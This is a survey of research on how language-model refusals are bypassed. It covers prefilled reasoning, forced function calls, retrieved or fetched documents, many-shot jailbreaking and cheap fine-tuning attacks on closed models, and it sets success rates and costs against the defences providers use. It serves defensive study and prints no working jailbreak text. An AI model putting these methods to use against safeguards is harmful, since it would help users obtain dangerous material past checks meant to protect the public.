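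Much of the reasoning trace's influence comes early. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests on which the outcome depended on the trace, then regenerated everything after each successive sentence. For a small model trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings with almost the same meaning led to StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on the same request. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually.

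*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found even less deliberation. A classifier reading the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether four models would ultimately refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. After the first 20% of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. The variation was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is an even split, which means a split of about 95 to 5 or more lopsided. Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it did change, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

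These findings are more compatible than they first seem, because Ri and colleagues averaged over large sets of requests, many of them clear-cut, while Yamaguchi and colleagues focused on borderline ones. Both found that the early tokens matter most, so for many models reasoning seems to move the shallow refusal decision from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. Consistent with this, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off neurons important for reasoning badly damaged a model's reasoning but left its refusals largely unchanged.

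Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested this directly by prefilling the reasoning. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had other models continue from it. On the StrongREJECT requests, the share of safe final answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, from 57.8% to 45.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B, which is from a different family. Prefilling with the safest model's reasoning made less safe models safer, raising the share for a 7-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 63.6%.

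Their fix resembles Qi and colleagues' training on harmful openings, but applies the idea to the model's reasoning. During reinforcement learning, half the safety prompts started the model with flawed reasoning, which was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to override the flawed reasoning to earn it. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model answered safely.

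| Test on StrongREJECT requests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training on flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Unsafe opening to the reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Entire reasoning replaced with unsafe text | 70.3% | 98.1% |
| Unsafe opening supplied three times | 69.7% | 97.4% |

The model achieved this without refusing more. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it scored 91.9% for helpfulness, compared with 78.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Reasoning can therefore add depth to refusal training when the training specifically rewards recovery from bad reasoning, though the evidence comes from small models.

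In all of these tests, the model still wrote its own final answer. Struppek and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-120B by leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the answer. To stop that attack, training on flawed reasoning would have to cover the final answer too.

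## Tools, retrieved documents, long inputs and visible reasoning

Refusal training relies heavily on examples in which a person asks a question and the model replies in prose. API customers also use models to fill in inputs to other software, answer from documents, continue conversations hundreds of turns long and return a record of their reasoning. Refusal training may not cover these uses, and provider filters sometimes miss them too.

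The same features let third parties attack the user. Someone can plant instructions in a web page or shared file, and a model that reads it may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Misuse safeguards are instead meant to stop a user who wants harmful help.

### Function calls

Function calling lets a model use other software. The customer describes each function's name, purpose and required inputs, called arguments. The model writes the arguments, the customer's software runs the function and returns the result, and the model uses the result in its answer.

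An attacker can define a function that takes a long piece of text as its argument, so that the model writes the harmful material there instead of in the chat reply. The function doesn't have to do anything, because the attacker can read the argument directly. Many APIs also let customers force the model to call a named function. This has an effect similar to prefilling, because the model has no ordinary reply in which to refuse and starts writing inside the argument, where a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

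Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, tested function calling soon after OpenAI added it to its Assistants API. They built an assistant for a fictional food delivery service, with functions for menus, orders and refunds. The assistant gave users the full technical description of its functions and called those functions with whatever inputs users supplied. It also proposed and attempted an attack on one of them. These failures mainly hurt the developer, who can limit the damage by giving the model only functions that are safe to expose to the public.

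Pelrine and colleagues also tested a jailbreak that uses function results and retrieved documents to get past GPT-4's refusals. This could work if the model gave those results and documents more authority than the user's messages. The attack failed, but they recommended repeating it on later models, because training a model to use tools could introduce the weakness.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, looked for harmful content in function-call arguments instead of in the final answer. They tested six models on 50 requests from AdvBench, with up to five tries per request and GPT-4 as the judge. Forced calls succeeded on 86% to 100% of requests. On three of the models, they also tested letting the model decide whether to make the call and, separately, sending the same text as an ordinary chat message.

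| Model | Forced call | Model may decline the call | Same text in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between forced calls and chat to weaker safety training on function arguments. But chat also leaves the model free to refuse, so comparing it with optional calls is more informative. When calls were optional, GPT-4o wrote harmful arguments no more readily than harmful chat replies, so its weakness came from the forced call. The other two models still complied with about a third of the requests, so their safeguards were weaker in function calls than in chat even without forcing.

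Google's filter stopped 34% and 30% of the harmful requests in two text-based attacks on Gemini, but it had no effect on the function-calling attack. Wu and colleagues also tested the function-calling attack in a chat product by building a custom version of ChatGPT with its own function, and the attack succeeded on every request.

A warning in the function description told the model to check for harm before calling the function. This cut the attack's success rate to 10% on GPT-4 Turbo and to zero on the three models in the table. But an attacker who writes the function also writes its description, so the provider would have to add the warning.

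Wu and colleagues also discussed stopping customers from forcing function calls as a defence, although developers would then need more careful prompts to get their functions used. Anthropic adopted this restriction on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which return an error when a customer tries to force a call. Customers can still offer tools and let the model choose whether to use them. Anthropic's release notes give no reason, so the change may have had nothing to do with misuse. Both models always reason before they answer, which may not fit well with a call fixed in advance. The restriction removes the setting in which the 2024 attack worked best, but the attack also succeeded 34% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when calls were optional. This suggests that a model also needs refusal training that covers function arguments.

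### Retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Companies use it to give a model current or private information without retraining. One might expect a harmless collection to leave the answers at least as safe as before.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that eight of eleven models were markedly less safe with retrieval. They put 5,592 harmful questions to the models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five models and separates results for harmless sets of documents from results for sets containing a harmful answer.

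| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer, so the overall rate for Llama 3 8B was

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

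Harmless documents contributed 7.5 points of this, or about four-fifths of the unsafe answers, and harmful ones 1.7. In a sample of such answers, An and colleagues found that some turned harmless information to a harmful purpose, such as using an article about police tracking devices to advise on evading pursuit. Others added harmful details from the model's own knowledge, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents.

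They suspect that a model asked to summarise sources treats the request as a reading task, which its safety training didn't cover. If so, part of the increase may come from the instruction to answer from the documents rather than from the documents themselves. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Gemma 7B appeared unaffected by retrieval because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on those harmless questions, and its unsafe answers barely increased when the documents were harmless, so a model can use documents well without giving up refusals.

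In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly. They wrote harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer and tested five small open-weight models on 346 of them. They asked each model the questions without documents, with a document containing the answer, with related documents that lacked it, and with unrelated documents. The table shows how often the models gave the correct harmful answer.

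| Model | No documents | Answer in a document | Related documents | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The largest increases came from documents that contained the answer. These increases overstate the risk of misuse when the attacker supplies the document, because the attacker already has the information. They matter more when the documents belong to a company and the attacker can reach them only through the model.

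Related documents that don't contain the answer are a better test of whether retrieval weakens refusal. For these, Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a separate measure, the share of answers that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled unsafe. This share stayed near or below its original level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi-4 and rose clearly for Qwen2.5. This effect is much weaker than the one An and colleagues found, although the models, questions and classifiers all differ.

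Every model was safest when the prompt included unrelated documents, so a longer prompt alone doesn't weaken refusal. Many of these safe answers said only that the documents lacked the information. A tester who counts them as refusals will overstate the model's safety, as with Gemma 7B.

Retrieval can also disrupt an attack. An and colleagues optimised strings that made Llama 3 8B answer harmful requests when the prompt contained no documents, but most of these strings failed once documents were added. Strings optimised with the documents in place did better but still lost much of their effect, because adding a string to the question changed which documents the search returned. Testing the model without retrieval can therefore underestimate how often plain harmful requests succeed against a retrieval system and overestimate how often optimised ones do.

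### Agents that fetch their own pages

An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps, and one of those tools often fetches web pages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Relevance as a Vulnerability*, 2026) tested whether fetching a page adds to the effect of reading it. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and gave the model each request with a page's address. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a grade of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. Across eight open-weight models, the average success rate rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

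| What the model received | Average harmfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Harmful request only | 1.80 |
| Page fetched in an earlier, harmless turn, then the request | 2.44 |
| Page text pasted into the prompt with the request | 2.47 |
| Request and address together, so the model fetched the page to answer | 2.66 |

Pasting the text accounts for 0.67 of the 0.86-point rise, and fetching accounts for the remaining 0.19. Nawal and colleagues attribute the effect of fetching to commitment, meaning that the model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching the page. The contrast between fetching before and after the request supports this, but the pattern reversed on DeepSeek-V3, one of six closed or API-hosted models they also tested.

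A page's subject mattered more than whether it approved of the harmful activity. Pages that warned against the activity raised average harmfulness from 1.80 to 2.25, and pages that gave instructions raised it to 2.91. The average was 1.72 with pages on unrelated subjects. After reading warning pages, the model often gave harmful details that the pages did not contain, and masking the words tied to the subject restored refusals. The pages therefore seem to bring out knowledge the model already has.

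This result agrees with RAG-Safety-Bench on the models the two studies share, although related documents had only a weak effect in RAG-Safety-Bench. Warning pages raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 and Llama 3.1 8B's only from 1.76 to 1.93, and left Gemma 3 12B's almost unchanged. Half of the eight open models in Nawal and colleagues' average belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which raises the average.

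Models with stronger safeguards changed far less. Warning pages raised average harmfulness by 0.07 points for Claude Sonnet and o4-mini and 0.09 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is therefore well established that retrieval makes small open-weight models less safe, but the effect on the best-defended closed models in this test was slight.

Two other studies of agents found similar effects. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested agents built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and found that having retrieval at all caused most of the decline in safety, while the amount of retrieved text mattered less. An and colleagues also found a change with a single document, but in their tests more documents made the models less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that when agents save notes on completed tasks and reuse them,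 harmless notes sometimes turn a safe response into an unsafe one, apparently because the notes focus on how to get a task done.

A provider might withdraw prefilling, but it can't withdraw retrieval, because a customer can paste a document into any prompt. It can use a filter instead, but Nawal and colleagues found that the filter's performance depends on its input. Given only the pages, Meta's Llama Guard 3 left 75% of them unflagged. Given the request and the page together, it caught 86.1% of harmful pairs and flagged none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, detection fell to 35.0%. The filter was mostly detecting the request, so an attacker who hides the purpose of a request would get past it much more often.

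### Long inputs and many-shot jailbreaking

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to get around refusals. The attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then puts the real request at the end. Ordinary chat products don't let users insert invented turns, so the basic attack needs API access. The attack is a long version of the full-turn prefill that Anthropic still permits.

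In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, tested the attack on Claude 2.0 with requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. It failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On a separate yes-or-no questionnaire about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers. The evidence across developers therefore comes from yes-or-no answers, which are easier to influence than detailed instructions.

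The attack's effect grows with the number of examples n according to a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer. It is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and large when the answer is very unlikely. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly adding examples makes it more likely, and K is the minimum that the left side cannot go below, however many examples are added. Suppose C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero.

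| Examples | Negative log-probability | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Every fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-probability. A tester who stopped at four examples would see a model that almost always refuses.

The law implies that a defence has to lower α, not just raise C. If safety training doubles C to 20, an attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach the same 54%. If it halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 65,536. Anil and colleagues found that supervised training and reinforcement learning raised C but didn't lower α. Training the model specifically to resist many-shot prompts also didn't prevent the attack when the prompt was long enough. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they were more vulnerable. Harmless tasks follow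 the same kind of law, which suggests that removing the weakness could also damage a model's ability to learn from examples.

The attacker doesn't need examples on the same subject as the request, so they can seek information without already having similar material. For requests about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked as well as matching examples. Changing the format of the invented conversation changed the attack's initial effectiveness but not how quickly it improved with more examples, so a filter that recognises only the standard format would offer little protection.

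*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. For newer closed models, the evidence is success rates, which are less precise. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that success rose with the number of examples, reaching 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples. With 32 examples, the success rate was 10.2% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's text gives the Llama figure for 64 examples, so it is unclear which number of examples is correct.

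These rates suggest that the plain attack has become much weaker against large hosted models. A gradually escalating conversation, which needs only chat access, succeeded on 46.0% of the same requests against GPT-4o and 57.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, none of the models is from 2026, and input limits have grown. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens, about fourteen times the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for harmful requests. If α were 0.5 and the law held that far, fourteen times as many examples would divide the negative log-probability by almost four. Outsiders can't easily check this on the newest closed models because fitting the law requires log-probabilities, which is also why Anil and colleagues left out Google's models in 2024.

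Chen and colleagues also studied what the examples do inside a model. In two small models, the activations for one fixed harmful request moved steadily, as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. They interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, with each example acting like a training step that lasts only for the current prompt:

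shift in activations ≈ −(η / N) × Σ (effect of a training step on example i)

N is the number of examples and η is the step size. The observed drift is good evidence, but the formula doesn't account for it. The formula averages over the examples, so with a fixed η, adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't increase the shift.

Their defence adds one fixed example of a refused request to the end of the input, after the user's message. It cut attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2% and on GPT-4o from 10.2% to 4.5%, and it barely affected refusals of harmless requests. The same example was much less effective elsewhere in the input, leaving success on Llama at 58.0% when placed at the start and 42.5% in the middle. The defence also reduced the success of both multi-turn attacks to zero on all four main models. This suggests that the attacks did not adapt to the defence, so the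 result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows it is there. Like other defences outside the weights, it protects only the copies that a provider runs.

### Reasoning that an attacker can read or edit

A model's visible reasoning can show an attacker which part of a request led to a refusal, and so what to reword. Log-probabilities help in the same way. The reasoning can also contain the harmful material itself, as it did when Struppek and colleagues prefilled DeepSeek-R1.

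Peng and colleagues showed that prefilling a model's reasoning with unsafe text can change its answer. The attack requires an interface that accepts reasoning as plain text from the user, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

Anthropic encrypts the reasoning blocks that Claude returns to API customers so that customers cannot read or rewrite them directly. But according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic introduced its September check for changes to the conversation before a block to prevent this. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts on Claude Fable 5.1.

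Anthropic's stated reason is distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output without permission. The company started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. This reason relates to misuse indirectly, since a model trained on Claude's reasoning could gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

The check probably makes some jailbreaks harder too, because it stops an attacker from taking reasoning in which Claude judged a harmless request acceptable and replaying it after a harmful one. But customers can choose to have mismatched blocks removed instead of receiving an error, and Claude then answers the edited conversation without them. Attackers can also still invent a history without any reasoning in it, so the check doesn't affect many-shot prompts. The announcement gives no measurements of jailbreak success with and without the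 check.

Other limits restrict which accounts and models can reuse a reasoning block. On Claude Fable 5.2 and three other recent models, the API ignores reasoning created by an unrelated account. Models older than Claude Fable 5.1 can't read that model's reasoning, and Anthropic says it restricts the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. This makes it harder for an attacker to have a strong model work out a problem and a less protected one write the harmful answer.

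Outside testers, like attackers, can't write flawed reasoning into an encrypted block, so repeating Peng and colleagues' test on Claude would need Anthropic's cooperation.

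## Fine-tuning APIs and the removal of refusals with few examples

Most of the attacks described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. A fine-tuning API lets a customer change those weights without seeing them. The customer supplies examples, and the provider uses them to train a private copy of the model, which the customer then uses as usual. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, warned in a policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The provider still runs the model and keeps its filters and account monitoring, but the customer can undo some of the refusal training.

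### What the customer uploads and what the provider checks

OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure. The customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of at least ten examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI trains the model on the file and returns the name of the new model. The guide recommends starting with 50 examples and suggests the service for jobs such as classifying documents or writing in a fixed format.

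Training searches for the change Δ in the weights θ that makes the customer's answers most probable:

choose Δ to minimise Σ −ln p(answer | prompt; θ + Δ)

The formula sums only over the customer's examples and has no safety term, so when an example conflicts with refusal training, fine-tuning pushes the model toward the example unless the provider adds something to prevent this.

Providers can screen the examples before training, add their own safety examples during training, test the tuned model before the customer can use it, and filter requests and answers afterwards. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any one category. Microsoft checks both the data and the tuned model on its Azure cloud service. If the training data contain harmful material above a set severity, the job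 fails, and Microsoft does not charge the customer and lists the kinds of harm it found.

### Why so little training is enough

Ordinary refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes those same tokens fastest, so a few examples can undo much of the refusal training.

This also explains why the model keeps its skills. It could already write the rest of the answer, so the examples add little to its abilities, and they don't contradict what it learned about chemistry or programming. They mainly change whether it refuses.

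Recent studies of the internals of fine-tuned models mostly support this account. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that steers harmful requests towards refusal, and that this also explains why developers can restore safety afterwards. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned speech models still detected harmful requests but no longer refused them. Openly harmful examples can do more damage. Leong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on them also weakened the model's internal signal that a request is harmful.

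### The first attacks, in 2023

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Within months, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful requests with answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They tested it on 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as harmful.

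"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) reports that a few harmful training examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's API raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, which the researchers trained on their own computers, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. The ten-example attack on Llama updated the weights only five times, although Meta had used far more data to train the model to refuse.

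GPT-4 was more capable and arguably better protected. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained it on 340 harmful examples as part of a testing exercise with OpenAI. The success rate on 59 test requests rose from 6.8% (4 answers) to 94.9% (56 answers). They estimated that anyone could repeat the process for under $245, with most of the money spent on writing the harmful requests and about $63 on training.

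An uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, a weaker model than GPT-4, wrote the example answers, so fine-tuning on them could have made GPT-4 as weak as that model. Zhan and colleagues used standard tests to check whether it had.

| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 Turbo before |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 82.0% | 81.3% | 69.0% |
| AGIEval, school and professional exams | 53.3% | 51.4% | 39.2% |
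| GSM8K, school mathematics | 37% | 35% | 2% |
| WinoGrande, common-sense reasoning | 85.1% | 82.1% | 54.9% |

The tuned model lost between one and three points on each test and stayed far ahead of GPT-3.5. The 94.9% success rate is less certain, because the test requests came from the same pool as the training requests and answers that mixed help with warnings counted as successes. When asked directly, the tuned model answered 10 of 16 harder requests that were written separately.

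Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4's fine-tuning service at about the same time and found that a filter rejected sets of 10 and 100 openly harmful examples. It also rejected the data that Zhan and colleagues had used, although those examples had still passed when Zhan's team retested them after reporting the problem to OpenAI. However, 100 examples with harmless answers passed the filter and raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 71.2%. In a separate test of misinformation, fine-tuning on 15 hostile examples about Hillary Clinton made GPT-4 answer neutral questions about her with strongly negative claims.

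The method used to test the tuned models matters as much as the training. Pelrine and colleagues put the beginning of a compliant answer into each request. One GPT-4 model tuned on harmless text gave harmful answers to 80.8% of requests with this addition but only 3.5% without it, so an auditor using plain requests would have judged it safe. The addition also raises weaker models' scores before any tuning. Untuned GPT-3.5 scored 63.7% in this test, compared with 1.8% in Qi's, so tuning could add at most 36 points.

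### Harm from harmless data

Most customers don't want to remove refusals, so Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and answers. One pass through either collection made both models less safe.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
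| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, which the researchers also used in the test. They suggest that fine-tuning may weaken safety because the model forgets its refusal training as it learns something else, or because data that reward helpfulness work against refusing. Safety fell furthest in a few categories, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it fall further, so a customer who chooses these settings carelessly can do more damage with the same data.

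Later studies found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards in other settings too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on school mathematics problems and found a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than harmful data caused. In the study of audio models, fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines what happens when an honest developer trains a model to answer harmless requests it had been refusing. The model may then also answer harmful ones.

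Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. GPT-4 went from 0.8% to only 1.3% after Pelrine and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 Alpaca examples, but the same examples raised GPT-3.5 from 63.7% to 87.1%. The effect evidently depends on the model and on the examples. A filter that judges whether each example is harmful would pass all of these collections.

An attacker can also use harmless data deliberately. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, tuned ten models on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, then tested them on the AdvBench requests. The attack success rate averaged 94.8%, close to the 97.3% with openly harmful examples. The rate was 97.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on GPT-4.1. Tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples, reached only 38.7% on average.

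Xie et al. attribute the loss of refusals to forgetting. A well-trained model already answers harmless questions much as the examples do, so ordinary training on them barely changes its weights. Xie's method first makes the model overfit, so that it memorises a response so rigidly that small changes to the weights alter its behaviour sharply. In that state, training on harmless examples changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on harmful ones, and the model loses its refusals. In support of this explanation, the attack's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 92.6% to 4.4% without the overfitting step, which shows that the harmless examples alone were not enough to remove most refusals.

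After training on only ten examples, the model overfit and tended to repeat itself when the researchers asked follow-up questions. It needed about 50 examples to give varied answers. A success rate based on single questions doesn't measure this repetition, which would matter to an attacker who wants sustained help.

Xie and colleagues also found that older attacks can be fragile. The attack from Qi's 2023 paper that teaches a model a new, obedient identity fell from 78% to 8% on Llama 2 in the worst case when they shuffled its ten examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) produced 150 tuned versions of two base models to test whether safety scores stay consistent when only details such as the random seed change, and found that they do not. A single tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe or unsafe.

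### Jailbreak-tuning

By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered fine-tuning for some of their closed models. That February, FAR.AI compared the strongest model that each company let customers tune (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro). It also tested an open-weight model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The researchers used jailbreak-tuning, in which the training examples include a jailbreak and teach the model to obey it. After training, the attacker includes the same jailbreak in each request.

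Before tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and the highest StrongREJECT score was Gemini's 6%. After tuning, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. The researchers also tried a dozen jailbreaks on the untuned models, and most raised the score far less than tuning did.

The comparison shows that all four sets of safeguards failed, but it doesn't support a ranking, because the researchers used 100 harmful examples for GPT-4o and Claude, 1,500 for the DeepSeek model and 5,000 for Gemini, with a different jailbreak for some models. A score above 80% is also weak evidence of quality. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but its answers had become much worse and it had stopped reasoning. The researchers read the answers and chose a different version for the comparison.

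In July, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a larger study also from FAR.AI. It covered five OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku, which was tuned through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI and Amazon screened training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples and three passes through the data. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. Tuning GPT-4.1, the newest model, took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in all.

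The study compared ten combinations of training and prompting, and graded answers to 60 StrongREJECT requests. Three kinds of attack are enough to show the pattern:

- Strong jailbreak prompts on untuned models scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others.
- Plain harmful examples, with no jailbreak in the training, brought GPT-4o to about 0.35.
- Jailbreak-tuning, with jailbreaks that set the model's wish to help against its safety training, reached 0.8 or more and gave the highest score on nearly every model.

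Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in training. Murphy and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders could both use this correlation, since trying a prompt costs far less than a tuning job. They caution that they had few data points, particularly for prompts that work well alone. Phrases unrelated to safety, which have no effect as prompts, sometimes made tuning more harmful too. On GPT-4o, adding instructions about writing style to plain harmful examples doubled their score to 0.7 or more. The effect was inconsistent on two small open-weight models, and the researchers don't know what causes it. In February, one of their hypotheses was that a jailbreak concentrates the training on a single weak point in the safeguards.

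Most of the tuned models kept their skills. Murphy and colleagues gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU, and three scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored worse after every kind of tuning. Attacks that used ciphers or rarely used languages stopped models from refusing but led to poor answers, so a tester who counted only refusals would rank these attacks too high. As in most studies of this kind, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

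The paper concludes that releasing any tunable model amounts to releasing an "evil twin" with the same abilities and no safeguards. That fairly describes what happened to refusal training, but it is too strong for the service as a whole. FAR.AI itself noted in February that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped the attacks it had used on the closed models. The scores show that no effective filter was operating on the tuned models at the time, which is more a failure of the providers' practice than proof that tuning can't be made safe. Neither study tested the harder question of whether a good output filter would hold against an attacker who expects one.

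### What each defence does to the measurement

Kazdan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to run an attack described earlier, in which the model learns to keep its opening refusal and then answer anyway. They used about 1,000 training examples, which cost about $85, and tested the models on the HEx-PHI requests. Their results on GPT-4o show how several defences can affect one set of numbers.

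| Training data for GPT-4o | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Openly harmful examples | Blocked before training |
| Ordinary instruction data | 4.3% |
| Examples that teach an obedient identity | 1.3% |
| Examples that open by agreeing | 6.0% |
| Kazdan and colleagues' attack | 57% |

The same attack took Claude 3 Haiku from 1.3% to 72%, and OpenAI paid the researchers a reward for reporting it.

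**Screening the data** can block an attack before training, which leaves no success rate to measure. The paper records this row as 0%, but that figure describes only the filter. The model never trained on the data, and it would almost certainly have complied if it had. Filters change, so every result needs a date. In 2023, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used and 21 of the answers, and the filter on the tuning service flagged none. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when asked to judge them, so better screening was already possible. By 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the 2023 attacks no longer worked. However, Xie and colleagues reported a 98.9% success rate for openly harmful data on GPT-4o in the same year that Kazdan's team found such data blocked. The two teams used different examples, and the filter must have treated them differently.

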